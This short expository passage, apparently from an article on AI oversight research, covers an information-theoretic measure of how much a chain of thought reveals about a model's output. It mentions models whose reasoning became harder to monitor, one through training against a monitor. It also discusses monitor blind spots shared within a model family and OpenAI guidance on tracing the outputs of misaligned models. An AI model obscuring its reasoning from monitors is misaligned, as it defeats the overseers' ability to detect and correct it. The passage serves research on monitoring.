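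$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C)$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. This needs no labels and no monitor's verdict. The researchers tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

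This reward does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. A chain of thought that applies a false theorem and leads predictably to a wrong answer could be just as informative about the output as a correct one. A monitor reading it might notice the error, but only if the monitor knows the theorem is false. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that a model and its monitor may have similar blind spots if they come from the same family, as Exame reported in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

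Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including as a grader or a source of training data, so that they can undo the effects of its outputs, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A developer who finds a blind spot in a critic could use the same records to identify the generators trained on its scores and any later critics trained on its labels.
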